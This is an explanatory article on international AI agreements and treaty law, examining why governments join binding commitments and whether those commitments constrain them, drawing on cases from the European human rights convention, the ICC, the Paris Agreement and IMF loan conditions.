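# Why governments join international AI agreements and whether binding commitments constrain them

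## What a government does when it joins an AI agreement

In international agreements on artificial intelligence, governments promise one another to develop, use or regulate AI in certain ways. The first significant ones date from 2019, and their number has grown quickly since 2023. Most are declarations, codes or pledges, which create no legal obligation. Two are treaties, which are binding under international law on the states that consent to them. One is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The other set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

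Why a government accepts such a commitment, and whether the commitment changes what it does, both depend on what joining involves. Press reports are often unclear about this. When 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) described them as founding members from that moment. Four months later, Russia, one of the 29, was still completing the legal step of accepting the agreement.

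*Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), published by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, sets out the rules for joining and leaving treaties. The convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, more than eight years after the United Kingdom ratified it in 1971. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states. The convention covers only treaties between states, so the EU follows parallel rules. When states join a treaty alongside the EU, the convention still governs their dealings with one another.

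### From negotiation to withdrawal

Negotiating a treaty commits a state to almost nothing. Its delegates need "full powers", a document authorising them to act for the state, unless they are heads of state, heads of government or foreign ministers. The negotiating states adopt the text by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. From then on, only procedural clauses apply, such as those on how states may join and when the treaty takes effect. The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states spent two years on the AI convention, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, but none of them had to sign it.

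A state formally endorses a treaty's text by signing it. Signature alone can bind the state if the treaty gives it that effect (Article 12), but most large treaties also require ratification. Between signature and ratification, Article 18 requires the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party, and the article sets no notice period.

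Article 18 requires much less than compliance with the treaty. Suppose a state signs a treaty that lets inspectors read its AI developers' training records. The state would breach Article 18 if it destroyed the records before ratifying, because there would be nothing left to inspect, but not if it merely continued to keep inspectors out. The broader a treaty's purpose, the harder it is to name an act that would defeat it. Even so, a signature is more than a symbolic gesture, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article on the convention, points out.

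By ratifying an agreement, a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect. Parliament often votes first, but that vote is a domestic step, and the state is committed only once it exchanges or deposits the document, or notifies the other states. The EU signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024. In March 2026 the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That left the decision to the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit (dnoticias.pt, *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026).

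Russia's process for joining WAICO was shorter. In November 2026 its prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify China, as Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's documents and receives such notices.

A state can also narrow its consent by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a clause for that state. It may do this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties instead include a choice in the text. Under the AI convention, each party decides how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations in which Norway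 undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures".

A treaty may not take effect as soon as a government ratifies it. Treaties usually require a set number of ratifications first. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60, reached that number in September 2025 and was due to take effect in January 2026, as reported in AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). If a treaty doesn't specify how it takes effect, every state that negotiated it must consent to be bound first.

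The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. As of 23 October 2026, only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications would have to come from states that are. The convention also requires a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, so it could not take effect before 2027. Until a treaty is in force, a state that has ratified it has only the Article 18 duty, and even that lapses if entry into force is "unduly delayed".

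Once a treaty enters into force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". The treaty does not apply to what the parties did before it entered into force, unless they intend otherwise. A state that consents later is bound from the date it consents, unless the treaty sets another date.

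A government usually needs domestic law to carry out a treaty. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect in the courts until Parliament legislates, while judges in some other countries can apply a ratified treaty directly. The Vienna Convention leaves this to national constitutions, but under Article 27 a party may not use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If parliament refuses to pass the necessary act, the state is in breach, even if the minister who signed the treaty was not at fault.

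Articles 54 to 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties govern withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end just because it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect, so an AI convention that took effect with five parties would survive the departure of one. Treaty obligations bind the state even after a change of government, so a new government that does not want to comply has to follow the exit procedure or break the law.

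### Legal form, precision and enforcement

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A text's status therefore depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title. Xinhua calls the WAICO text an agreement and Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty, and the two descriptions are consistent. Drafters usually show whether they intend legal obligations through their verbs ("shall" in a treaty, "intend to" or "will work towards" in a declaration) and by including or omitting clauses on ratification and entry into force.

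A government that ignores a treaty in force breaks international law, and after a serious breach the other parties may suspend the treaty towards it or end it altogether (Article 60). Ignoring a declaration may draw damaging complaints from other governments, but it gives them no legal claim. A government can also drop a declaration at any time without notice. Declarations are quick to conclude because they are not legally binding, so ministers can usually endorse one at a summit without asking parliament.

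A text can be legally binding and still require little that anyone could check. The AI convention is the closest example. It creates legal duties for its parties, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes those duties as principles-based and flexible, and expects exemptions, including one for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal.

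The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement formed in 1987 among states that export missile technology, is the reverse case. It is not a treaty, but its guidelines contain figures that an export official can apply directly. Members are to presume strongly against exporting any complete rocket system that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. A government that approved such a sale would break no treaty, but the other members could see that it had departed from the guidelines.

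Enforcement, the means of penalising a state that breaks its commitments, varies separately from both. The missile regime has no body that punishes members, and each government decides on its own export licences. The AI convention, once in force, will have a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of its members to interpret the text and follow how they carry it out. Portfolio notes that this is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. By contrast, a lender can withhold the next instalment from a government that misses a target in a loan programme, even if the programme is not a treaty. Whether an agreement is "legally binding" may therefore not be the fact about it that matters most for conduct.

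### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance means that a state does what its commitment requires, for whatever reason. Treaty effect is the difference between what the state does under the commitment and what it would have done without it, so a state can comply perfectly with a treaty that has not changed its behavior.

The EU's ratification of the AI convention comes close to a government committing to what its law already requires. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies in its territory through its AI Act. The Act is dated 13 June 2024, and the EU signed the convention that September. If the convention entered into force tomorrow, the EU could meet this part of it with existing law. Compliance would be high, but the convention would have caused almost none of it on this point. That could change later, for instance if a future majority wanted to weaken the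 AI Act but held back because of the convention.

Compliance is fairly easy to observe if the agreement's text is precise enough. Measuring a treaty's effect requires estimating what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Simply comparing members with non-members will often mislead, because states that would have behaved as required anyway are the most likely to join (the selection effect).

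### Why governments join

Seven motives recur in explanations of why governments join.

- Mutual restraint: a government accepts a limit because its rivals accept it too, which is one reason why researchers want AI treaties, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, since competition between states could otherwise lead them to neglect safety.
- Lock-in: a government puts a rule that it favours into an international commitment so that a later government will find it harder to repeal.
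- Blame deflection: a government presents a costly measure as something an outside body or agreement requires, so that voters and industry blame it less.
- Reputation: a government shows that it stands for responsible AI, and Portfolio observes that signatories of the AI convention collect this benefit before they have to change their domestic rules in any detail.
- Access to technology or markets: a government expects equipment, training or trade in return, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) puts help with AI capacity first among WAICO's priorities.
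- Pressure from allies: a government joins because a state on which it depends for security or trade wants it to.
- Influence over the rules: a government joins, or founds, an organisation in order to shape what it later asks of everyone, which is how SESEC interprets China's part in WAICO.

Most governments probably act on several of these motives at once, and their official statements tend to mention the flattering ones. The motives lead to different expectations about what happens after signing. A government that wants only the reputation gets most of it by signing and has little reason to hurry through ratification. Lock-in works poorly without ratification, and it works better when the treaty is harder to leave. A government that seeks mutual restraint needs its rivals to ratify and also needs a way to check what they do afterwards.

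### The main AI agreements

Counts of WAICO's signatories differ because states kept joining. SESEC lists 37, made up of the original 29 and eight that joined shortly after. By the autumn, La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) both gave the figure as 38. The Business Times' *Waico* (2026) notes that no G7 or EU state was among the original signatories. China says it was the first to ratify.

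It is less clear whether the WAICO agreement is in force. Клерк.ру gives 26 November 2026 as its effective date, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it, and may have confused the two. The table is current as of December 2026. Its last column does not apply to non-binding texts, because they do not enter into force. The totals for these texts are approximate where governments added their names over time.

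| Agreement | Date | Legal form | Signatories or endorsers | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | Binding | 20 states and the EU; only the EU has ratified | No |
| Agreement establishing WAICO | July 2026 | Binding | 38 states | Unconfirmed |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | Non-binding | Over 40 | Not applicable |
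| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | Non-binding | 193 member states at adoption | Not applicable |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | Non-binding | The G7 states and the EU | Not applicable |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Non-binding | 28 states and the EU | Not applicable |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | Non-binding | Over 50 states | Not applicable |
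| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Non-binding | 10 states and the EU | Not applicable |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Non-binding | About 60 | Not applicable |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Non-binding | About 90 | Not applicable |

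## Binding future governments: the European Convention on Human Rights

A government that uses a treaty for lock-in gives up some of its own freedom in order to limit a later government's. The best-studied case is the European Convention on Human Rights, which members of the Council of Europe signed in 1950 and which took effect in 1953. The convention protects a list of civil and political rights, and a court in Strasbourg can rule that a national law violates them, even if an elected parliament passed it. Nearly all complaints come from individuals, usually against their own government, and states almost never bring cases against one another, so mutual restraint between rivals cannot explain why governments wanted such a court.

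### Who wanted a court in 1950

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), looked for the explanation in the negotiations of 1949–50. The governments disagreed about whether the court's jurisdiction and the right of individuals to file complaints ("individual petition") should be compulsory for every member. Without both requirements, the convention would have been little more than a declaration. Moravcsik counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both to be compulsory, and sorted the countries by how long each had been a democracy without a break. He counted a home-grown undemocratic regime such as Vichy France as a break, but not German occupation.

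| Democracy in 1950 | Wanted both compulsory | Opposed making one or both compulsory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New (unbroken only since some date between 1920 and 1950) | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established (unbroken since before 1920) | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Unstable or incomplete | None | Greece, Turkey |

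West Germany took part without a vote, Belgium changed sides late in the talks, and Luxembourg abstained on some of the measures.

Moravcsik's explanation is that the new democracies feared their own future governments. Hitler and Mussolini had first come to power by constitutional means, and in 1950 the Communists were France's largest party by votes. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, the Socialist deputy whom Fascists killed in 1924. Supporters thought a ruling from Strasbourg would alert judges, members of parliament and voters at home while they could still act. Few expected foreign governments to step in.

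An established democracy would give up as much freedom by joining as a new one, but had much less to gain. Britain is the best-documented example because its confidential papers are available. The Foreign Office told the cabinet that the convention matched British law in all but a few "comparatively trivial cases". Its legal adviser, W. E. Beckett, was nevertheless "dead against anything like an international court" that individuals could use, and the foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, told his negotiators to veto a compulsory right of individual petition even if no other country joined them. French politicians worried that Communists would win an election, while British officials worried that a few Communists and cranks would file lawsuits. Moravcsik concludes that Britain's objections were no weightier than those other countries had set aside, but nobody in Britain saw a domestic benefit to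 offset them.

### Other explanations for the vote

The United States was absent from the talks on the convention, and Britain opposed compulsory enforcement. Moravcsik also found no document in which a government threatened another or offered it aid to change its position. This evidence counts against realist scholars, who explain treaties by the power of the states involved and would expect strong democracies to have imposed the convention on weak ones. Britain had some of the best-organised campaign groups in Europe, yet its government ignored their pleas for compulsory enforcement, and national positions hardly moved during the talks. That counts against scholars who stress ideals, who would expect the oldest democracies and their campaigners to have led and persuaded the rest.

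Several more specific explanations also fit the countries' positions poorly. Among the colonial powers, Britain and the Netherlands were opposed, while France and Belgium were in favour. Countries that Germany had invaded were on both sides, as were countries with a strong tradition of parliamentary sovereignty.

Foreign policy did play some part. Teitgen wanted a stable German democracy partly for French security, so he was trying to bind future German governments as well as French ones. Once Britain had made the court and individual petition optional, it signed largely because it feared a totalitarian revival on the continent.

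The evidence is thin. It covers fifteen governments at a single moment, and the confidential record comes from only one of them, which opposed compulsory enforcement. For the supporters, Moravcsik relies on votes and public speeches, though he warns that what governments say is often weak evidence of their motives. The pattern survives some recoding. If France is counted as an established democracy, six of the eight countries in that group still opposed compulsory enforcement. Later events fit the lock-in explanation less well. Over the next five decades, every West European government accepted the optional clauses, even as their democracies became safer. Moravcsik acknowledges that lock-in cannot be the main explanation for this.

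### When lock-in pays

Suppose a government values keeping a rule in force through the next term at 100. It has a 40% chance of losing the election, and if it loses, there is an 80% chance that the new government will repeal the rule. A treaty would reduce that chance of repeal to 30%. The treaty therefore raises the rule's chance of surviving by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2, which is worth 20 to the government.

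Against this, the government may win and find that the treaty stops it from changing the rule when it would like to. Say that this would cost it 20. It has a 60% chance of winning, so the expected cost is 12, and joining leaves it 8 better off. More generally, lock-in pays when

*p* × *V* × (*r* − *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the chance of losing office, *V* the value of the rule, *r* and *t* the chances of repeal without and with the treaty, and *c* the cost of lost freedom to a government that stays in office.

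| Case | Chance of losing office | Chance of repeal without and with treaty | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 40% | 80%, 30% | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Government is almost sure to win | 5% | 80%, 30% | 2.5 | 19 | −16.5 |
| Treaty is easy to leave or ignore | 40% | 80%, 70% | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Opposition mostly accepts the rule | 40% | 20%, 5% | 6 | 12 | −6 |
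| Treaty is more intrusive (*c* = 50) | 40% | 80%, 30% | 20 | 30 | −10 |

In this example, a government gains from joining the stronger treaty once its chance of losing office passes about 29%, but gains from joining the weak one only above 67%. If "losing office" means losing it to an anti-democratic party, France and Italy in 1950 were close to the first row and Britain was close to the second.

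In theory, a government that is almost certain to lose power has the most to gain from a binding treaty, but it may leave office before it can ratify one. Moravcsik adds that a government can lock in a policy only if a consensus of foreign governments supports it, since they help to write and interpret the treaty. A government that wants strict rules therefore cannot protect them through a treaty if the other members want loose ones.

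### Tests on other agreements

Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse tested a broader version of the argument in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006). They reasoned that leaders of new democracies struggle to convince others that reforms will last, and that a government has more to lose by backsliding if it belongs to an international organisation, especially one made up mostly of democracies. Using data on memberships from 1965 to 2000, they found that countries moving towards democracy were more likely to join. This fits the lock-in argument, but new democracies may also join for aid or recognition, or because organisations that used to exclude them now let them in.

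If lock-in is the motive, new democracies should be especially drawn to organisations that impose heavy burdens on their members. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse make this argument about human rights institutions, reasoning that a burdensome commitment sends a credible signal to audiences at home and abroad, whereas mature democracies and dictatorships gain little in return for giving up sovereignty. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* distinguishes the prediction that human rights bodies should attract recently democratised governments from the prediction that they should attract governments with weak democratic institutions. It also questions the design of the tests by Moravcsik and by Mansfield and Pevehouse.

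The International Criminal Court has caused the sharpest dispute. It tries individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts are unwilling or unable to. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) tracked up to 189 countries quarterly from 1998 to 2007 and estimated what made ratification more likely. Compared with non-democracies without a recent civil war, non-democracies with one ratified at 2.8 times the rate. Democracies without a recent civil war ratified at more than twelve times the baseline rate, and democracies with one at only about 0.4 times.

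Simmons and Danner interpret the first of these results as self-binding. When rebels do not trust a government, it can make its promise to avoid atrocities more believable by exposing its own officials to prosecution. A peaceful democracy joins because it expects that its citizens will never be prosecuted. A democracy with a recent war can punish offenders in its own courts, so it gains little from joining, and it risks more than a peaceful one does.

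This kind of self-binding concerns a government's own promises today, but Simmons and Danner also tested whether governments had joined the International Criminal Court to bind their successors. If so, unstable and transitional regimes with a recent civil war should have ratified faster than stable ones. They did not, and Simmons and Danner report "little evidence" for the idea. *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* disputes even their main result. Its analysis suggests that the court mostly attracted states it would not constrain. Democracies with little internal violence, which would find it easiest to comply, were the most likely to join, while non-democracies with weak legal systems and a violent past tended to stay out.

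Lock-in can also protect a government from pressure while it is still in office. *The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (1998), by Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, models a government that takes contributions from industries seeking tariffs. Investors expect protection, so they put too much capital into the protected industry. The industry then bargains with the government over the tariff and compensates it for the immediate harm to consumers, but not for the capital already misallocated. The government may therefore do better to sign a free-trade agreement before the lobbying starts. A government that bargains badly with lobbies is more likely to want such an agreement, because it gets little in return for the tariff.

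This is a theoretical model, not a test, but it fits a case Moravcsik mentions. Mexico won relatively few economic concessions when it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement, and many analysts concluded that it wanted to make its own market reforms harder to reverse.

### What holds a later government to a treaty

In the numerical example, the treaty was valuable because it cut the chance of repeal from 80% to 30%. A treaty has that effect only if the later government would face consequences for breaking or leaving it.

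Domestic courts are one such obstacle, but they often need legislation before they can enforce a treaty. Clement Attlee's government ratified the human rights convention without passing a law to give it effect in Britain, and at first it changed little there. Even so, the Lord Chancellor predicted that a future government "might be forced to concede" the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction, and wanted a clause letting states leave on six months' notice. Britain accepted individual petition in 1966, and the Human Rights Act 1998 let British judges apply the convention's rights themselves. Since then, a government that wants to be free of those rights at home has had to change an Act of Parliament as well as leave the treaty.

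Helfer points out in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that withdrawing from a treaty sometimes ends its obligations in international law but leaves them in force in domestic law, or the reverse. A rule that a government has written into domestic law may therefore outlast the country's membership of the treaty that prompted it.

Most treaties allow exit, and governments use that right more often than lawyers used to assume. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one for every 21. The withdrawals were concentrated in few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member through withdrawal. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

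These figures include some exits that are only administrative, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has ratified the revised version. They also omit threats to withdraw, which can win concessions without an exit. A low exit rate does not show that treaties constrain governments, because a government has no reason to leave a treaty that requires nothing of it or that it can safely ignore.

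Helfer describes a trade-off in drafting exit clauses. If leaving is easy, more states will join and they may accept deeper commitments, but they will also leave when compliance becomes inconvenient. If leaving is hard, some states will stay out, and those that join may break the treaty when compliance becomes more difficult. A government that wants to bind its successors needs a treaty that is hard to leave, which may deter the partners it needs.

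In 1967 army officers seized power in Greece, a party to the convention, in the kind of takeover the convention's supporters had feared. Other members brought a case against the regime, and in 1969 it gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe and the convention. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the dictatorship fell. The convention made the regime's abuses more damaging diplomatically, but it did not prevent the coup or stop the regime from withdrawing.

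Some treaty obligations continue after a state leaves. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a state must give a year's notice before withdrawing and remains bound by duties it took on as a member. The Philippines joined in 2011 and left in 2019 under President Rodrigo Duterte, whose police had killed thousands of people in a campaign against drugs. In March 2025, the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte on a warrant from the court for crimes allegedly committed before the withdrawal took effect. An earlier government's ratification exposed a later president to prosecution, but it did not stop the killings, and Duterte was arrested only after he had left office and fallen out with his successor.

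The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 without asking the Senate, treating it as an agreement the president could make alone. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave. The agreement does not allow a party to give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and the notice takes another year to have effect, so the United States remained a party until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and membership resumed in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three-year bar had expired, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

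The exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but it did not keep American climate policy in place. When Trump announced the first withdrawal, he said the country would immediately stop implementing the agreement, which does not legally oblige a country to meet its own emissions target. Senate consent might not have helped much either, since in January 2026 Trump also announced that the country would leave the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

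### The 2023 US order on AI

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. Congress had not passed a law requiring those reports, but the order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke the order and did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. By the logic of the numerical example, Biden had strong reason to want lock-in, because he might well lose office to an opponent who was almost certain to repeal the rule.

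His administration's international commitments did not protect the reporting rule. It approved the G7 code of conduct on the day it issued the order and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two days later, but neither created a legal duty to keep the rule. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but did not ratify it, and the convention does not require companies to send such reports to a government anyway.

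A binding agreement that the president could join alone would probably have constrained Trump no more than the Paris Agreement did. Suppose one had required governments to collect these reports, taken effect in January 2024 and copied the Paris exit clause. The United States could not have left before January 2028, but Trump could still have revoked the order on his first day. That would have breached the agreement, but it would still have ended the reporting rule. Other members might have complained or withheld their own information. Whether that would have changed his mind depends on how much he valued what they offered.

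A law passed by Congress would have been much harder to remove, since a president cannot repeal a statute by order. But a statute would have protected the reporting rule with or without a treaty. The treaty would have discouraged repeal and perhaps given Congress a reason to legislate in the first place. The treaty would also have needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. An AI treaty could therefore have strengthened a rule that already had broad support in Congress, but not replaced that support.

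There is no good evidence so far that any government has joined an AI agreement in order to bind its successors. Biden's signature of the AI convention two months before an election is consistent with this motive, but also with a wish to appear cooperative, and a signature was a weak way to bind Trump. The EU ratified the convention with its AI Act already in place, and it amended that Act in the same year. Official statements are unlikely to reveal governments' motives. When Simmons and Danner examined what governments said about the International Criminal Court, they found mostly bland remarks about justice and the rule of law, and turned to the pattern of ratifications instead. That method can't be used for the AI convention until more parties have ratified it.

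## Shifting blame for costly measures: IMF loans and chip-equipment controls

A government may want an outside commitment to bind its successors or to help it overcome its current opponents. Most research on the second motive concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to governments that are short of it. In return, the borrower promises policy changes, typically spending cuts, tax rises and higher interest rates. The political scientist James Vreeland argues in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003) that some governments want these conditions, whereas the usual view is that governments accept them because they need the money.

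This argument has two versions. In the first, blame deflection, a government hopes voters will blame the IMF for an unpopular policy. In the second, which Vreeland calls tipping the balance, the government wants to make the policy harder for parliament or a coalition partner to reject, whoever gets the blame. Vreeland treats the two as separate but related. The evidence for the second is considerably better.

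### How an outside commitment overcomes a veto

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups whose approval they need at home. Putnam calls the range of deals that would win this approval a country's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

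A foreign demand can change what is acceptable at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a faction already wanted the measure but could not get it adopted. Putnam argues that neither the factions nor the foreign demands would have succeeded alone.

IMF loans suit this strategy because parliament does not have to approve them first. As Vreeland explains in *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements* (2004), the finance minister sends the Fund a letter setting out the promised policies, and once the Fund's board approves the programme, it begins. Parliament may still have to vote on the tax rises or spending cuts. But if it rejects them, the country may lose the loan, creditors may refuse to reschedule its debts, and investors may leave.

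Suppose a coalition partner would lose 5 units of support by backing a tax rise and none by blocking it. The partner blocks it. If the president first signs an IMF agreement, blocking the tax might damage the economy and lose the partner 8 units. The partner now does better to vote for the tax, although it would have preferred no agreement. If backing the tax would lose it 12 units, it still votes against. The strategy therefore works only on opponents who expect to lose more by blocking the policy than by accepting it.

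Leaders should want an IMF programme more when they face more "veto players", the people or bodies whose consent a policy change requires. But the Fund should prefer governments that can deliver what they promise, which is harder with more veto players. Vreeland tested this with data on 179 countries from 1975 to 1996. Controlling for income per head, he estimated that the chance of a country being in an IMF programme rose from 23% with one veto player to 41% with three or four, then fell to 35% with five. This pattern fits the argument but does not show which leaders wanted the IMF's conditions.

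### Uruguay's loan of 1990

Uruguay did not need a loan when it signed an IMF agreement in December 1990. Its balance of payments was in surplus, and its reserves could pay for 7.7 months of imports, compared with 3.7 months in the rest of Latin America. It used less than a tenth of the $136.7 million on offer.

President Luis Alberto Lacalle lacked political support, as Vreeland recounts in the chapter *Analytically Significant Cases*. Lacalle had personally won only 22% of the vote. His party held 40% of the seats in Congress, and its agreement with a rival party was not binding. He wanted to close a budget deficit of 3% of GDP and sell state companies, but both main parties had long rewarded their supporters with public jobs and benefits.

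Within two weeks of taking office in March 1990, Lacalle announced that he was preparing an IMF agreement. His government said that the programme required raising value added tax to 22%, the basic income tax rate from 17% to 20.5%, and import duties. In July it announced that it had reached a deal, which it signed five months later. Lacalle could therefore use the IMF's conditions against his opponents before signing the agreement. The programme's target was a deficit of 2.5% of GDP, but the year ended with a surplus of 0.37%.

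The Fund added to the pressure in 1991 by withholding its approval for $865 million in loans from two development banks while Congress was considering new taxes and wage changes. Uruguay wanted the loans to buy back foreign debt. Congress also passed a law approving the sale of the state telephone company, but opponents forced a referendum, and about 70% of voters voted to repeal it.

Lacalle seems to have gained leverage over legislators without escaping blame from voters. His approval rating was 18% in August 1990, when the IMF's conditions were already public, and he had faced eight general strikes by the end of his term. His case supports the argument about tipping the balance, but it is poor evidence for blame deflection. Congress might have accepted some of the tax rises even without the IMF, since inflation had passed 100%.

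Vreeland chose Uruguay because it is an extreme case. For *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003), he searched 7,011 yearly observations of 199 countries for the borrower that least needed a loan. Uruguay shows that a government can want IMF conditions for their own sake, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

Nigeria shows why a government might hide that it wants the IMF involved. In 1983, officials privately told the *Financial Times* that they wanted the IMF "to get the alibis to persuade the politicians of what we need to do". In public, President Shehu Shagari said that the IMF would not dictate to Nigeria. He put off an agreement until after the August election, and won support for his austerity measures because he had introduced them without the Fund. Vreeland uses the term "sovereignty costs" for the support that a leader loses by appearing to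 take orders from abroad.

### Whether blame moves

Politicians do blame international bodies, but this depends largely on who carries out the policy. In *Multilevel blame games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2019) collected 480 statements of blame about three disputed EU migration policies from nine newspapers between 2010 and 2016. The table covers the statements by national governments.

| Policy | Who carries it out | Statements by national governments | Share blaming EU bodies |
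| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Border control | Frontex, an EU agency | 65 | 77% |
| Asylum | National governments | 228 | 20% |
| Welfare for citizens of other EU states | Needs no active implementation | 55 | 87% |

On asylum, governments mostly blamed national authorities, often those of other countries. Austrian and German ministers, for example, accused Italy of letting refugees travel north. The newspapers studied came mainly from northern and central Europe, so criticism of southern and eastern governments may be overrepresented. The study measured politicians' statements and did not test whether voters believed them.

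Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, tested whether voters believe governments that blame the IMF. They ran the study in Kenya, which was raising taxes under an IMF programme, and showed each of 1,946 people one of three invented newspaper articles. The first described the need for economic reforms. The second said that the IMF had required the reforms and the government had little choice. The third added that the opposition blamed the government.

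The article blaming the IMF raised readers' blame of the Fund by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When readers had to choose one culprit, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose President William Ruto. But the article had no detectable effect on how they rated his responsibility separately, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for Ruto rose by only 0.07 to 0.1 standard deviations, and this gain shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant when the article included the opposition's reply.

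Kenyans protested in large numbers against further tax rises in June 2024. Many blamed both the IMF and Ruto, who withdrew the tax bill.

*The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) reports a June 2023 experiment in Pakistan that tested two government strategies: openly blaming the IMF, and keeping quiet in the hope that others would blame it. Neither shifted responsibility to the IMF, although the researchers considered Pakistan a typical case for the theory.

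IMF involvement can also make austerity more popular by raising voters' confidence that the crisis will be solved, even if they don't blame the government any less. *IMF Interventions* (Hübscher 2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,200 respondents in each of Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Respondents disliked the loss of sovereignty, but they thought the crisis was more likely to be solved if the IMF stepped in. On average, the second view outweighed the first, so IMF involvement raised support for unpopular policies.

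Voters sometimes blame neither the government nor an international body. Large depositors in Cyprus lost money in the 2013 banking crisis. Poullikka's survey in *The 2013 Cypriot Banking Crisis and Blame Attribution* found that people mainly blamed the national central bank and the banks.

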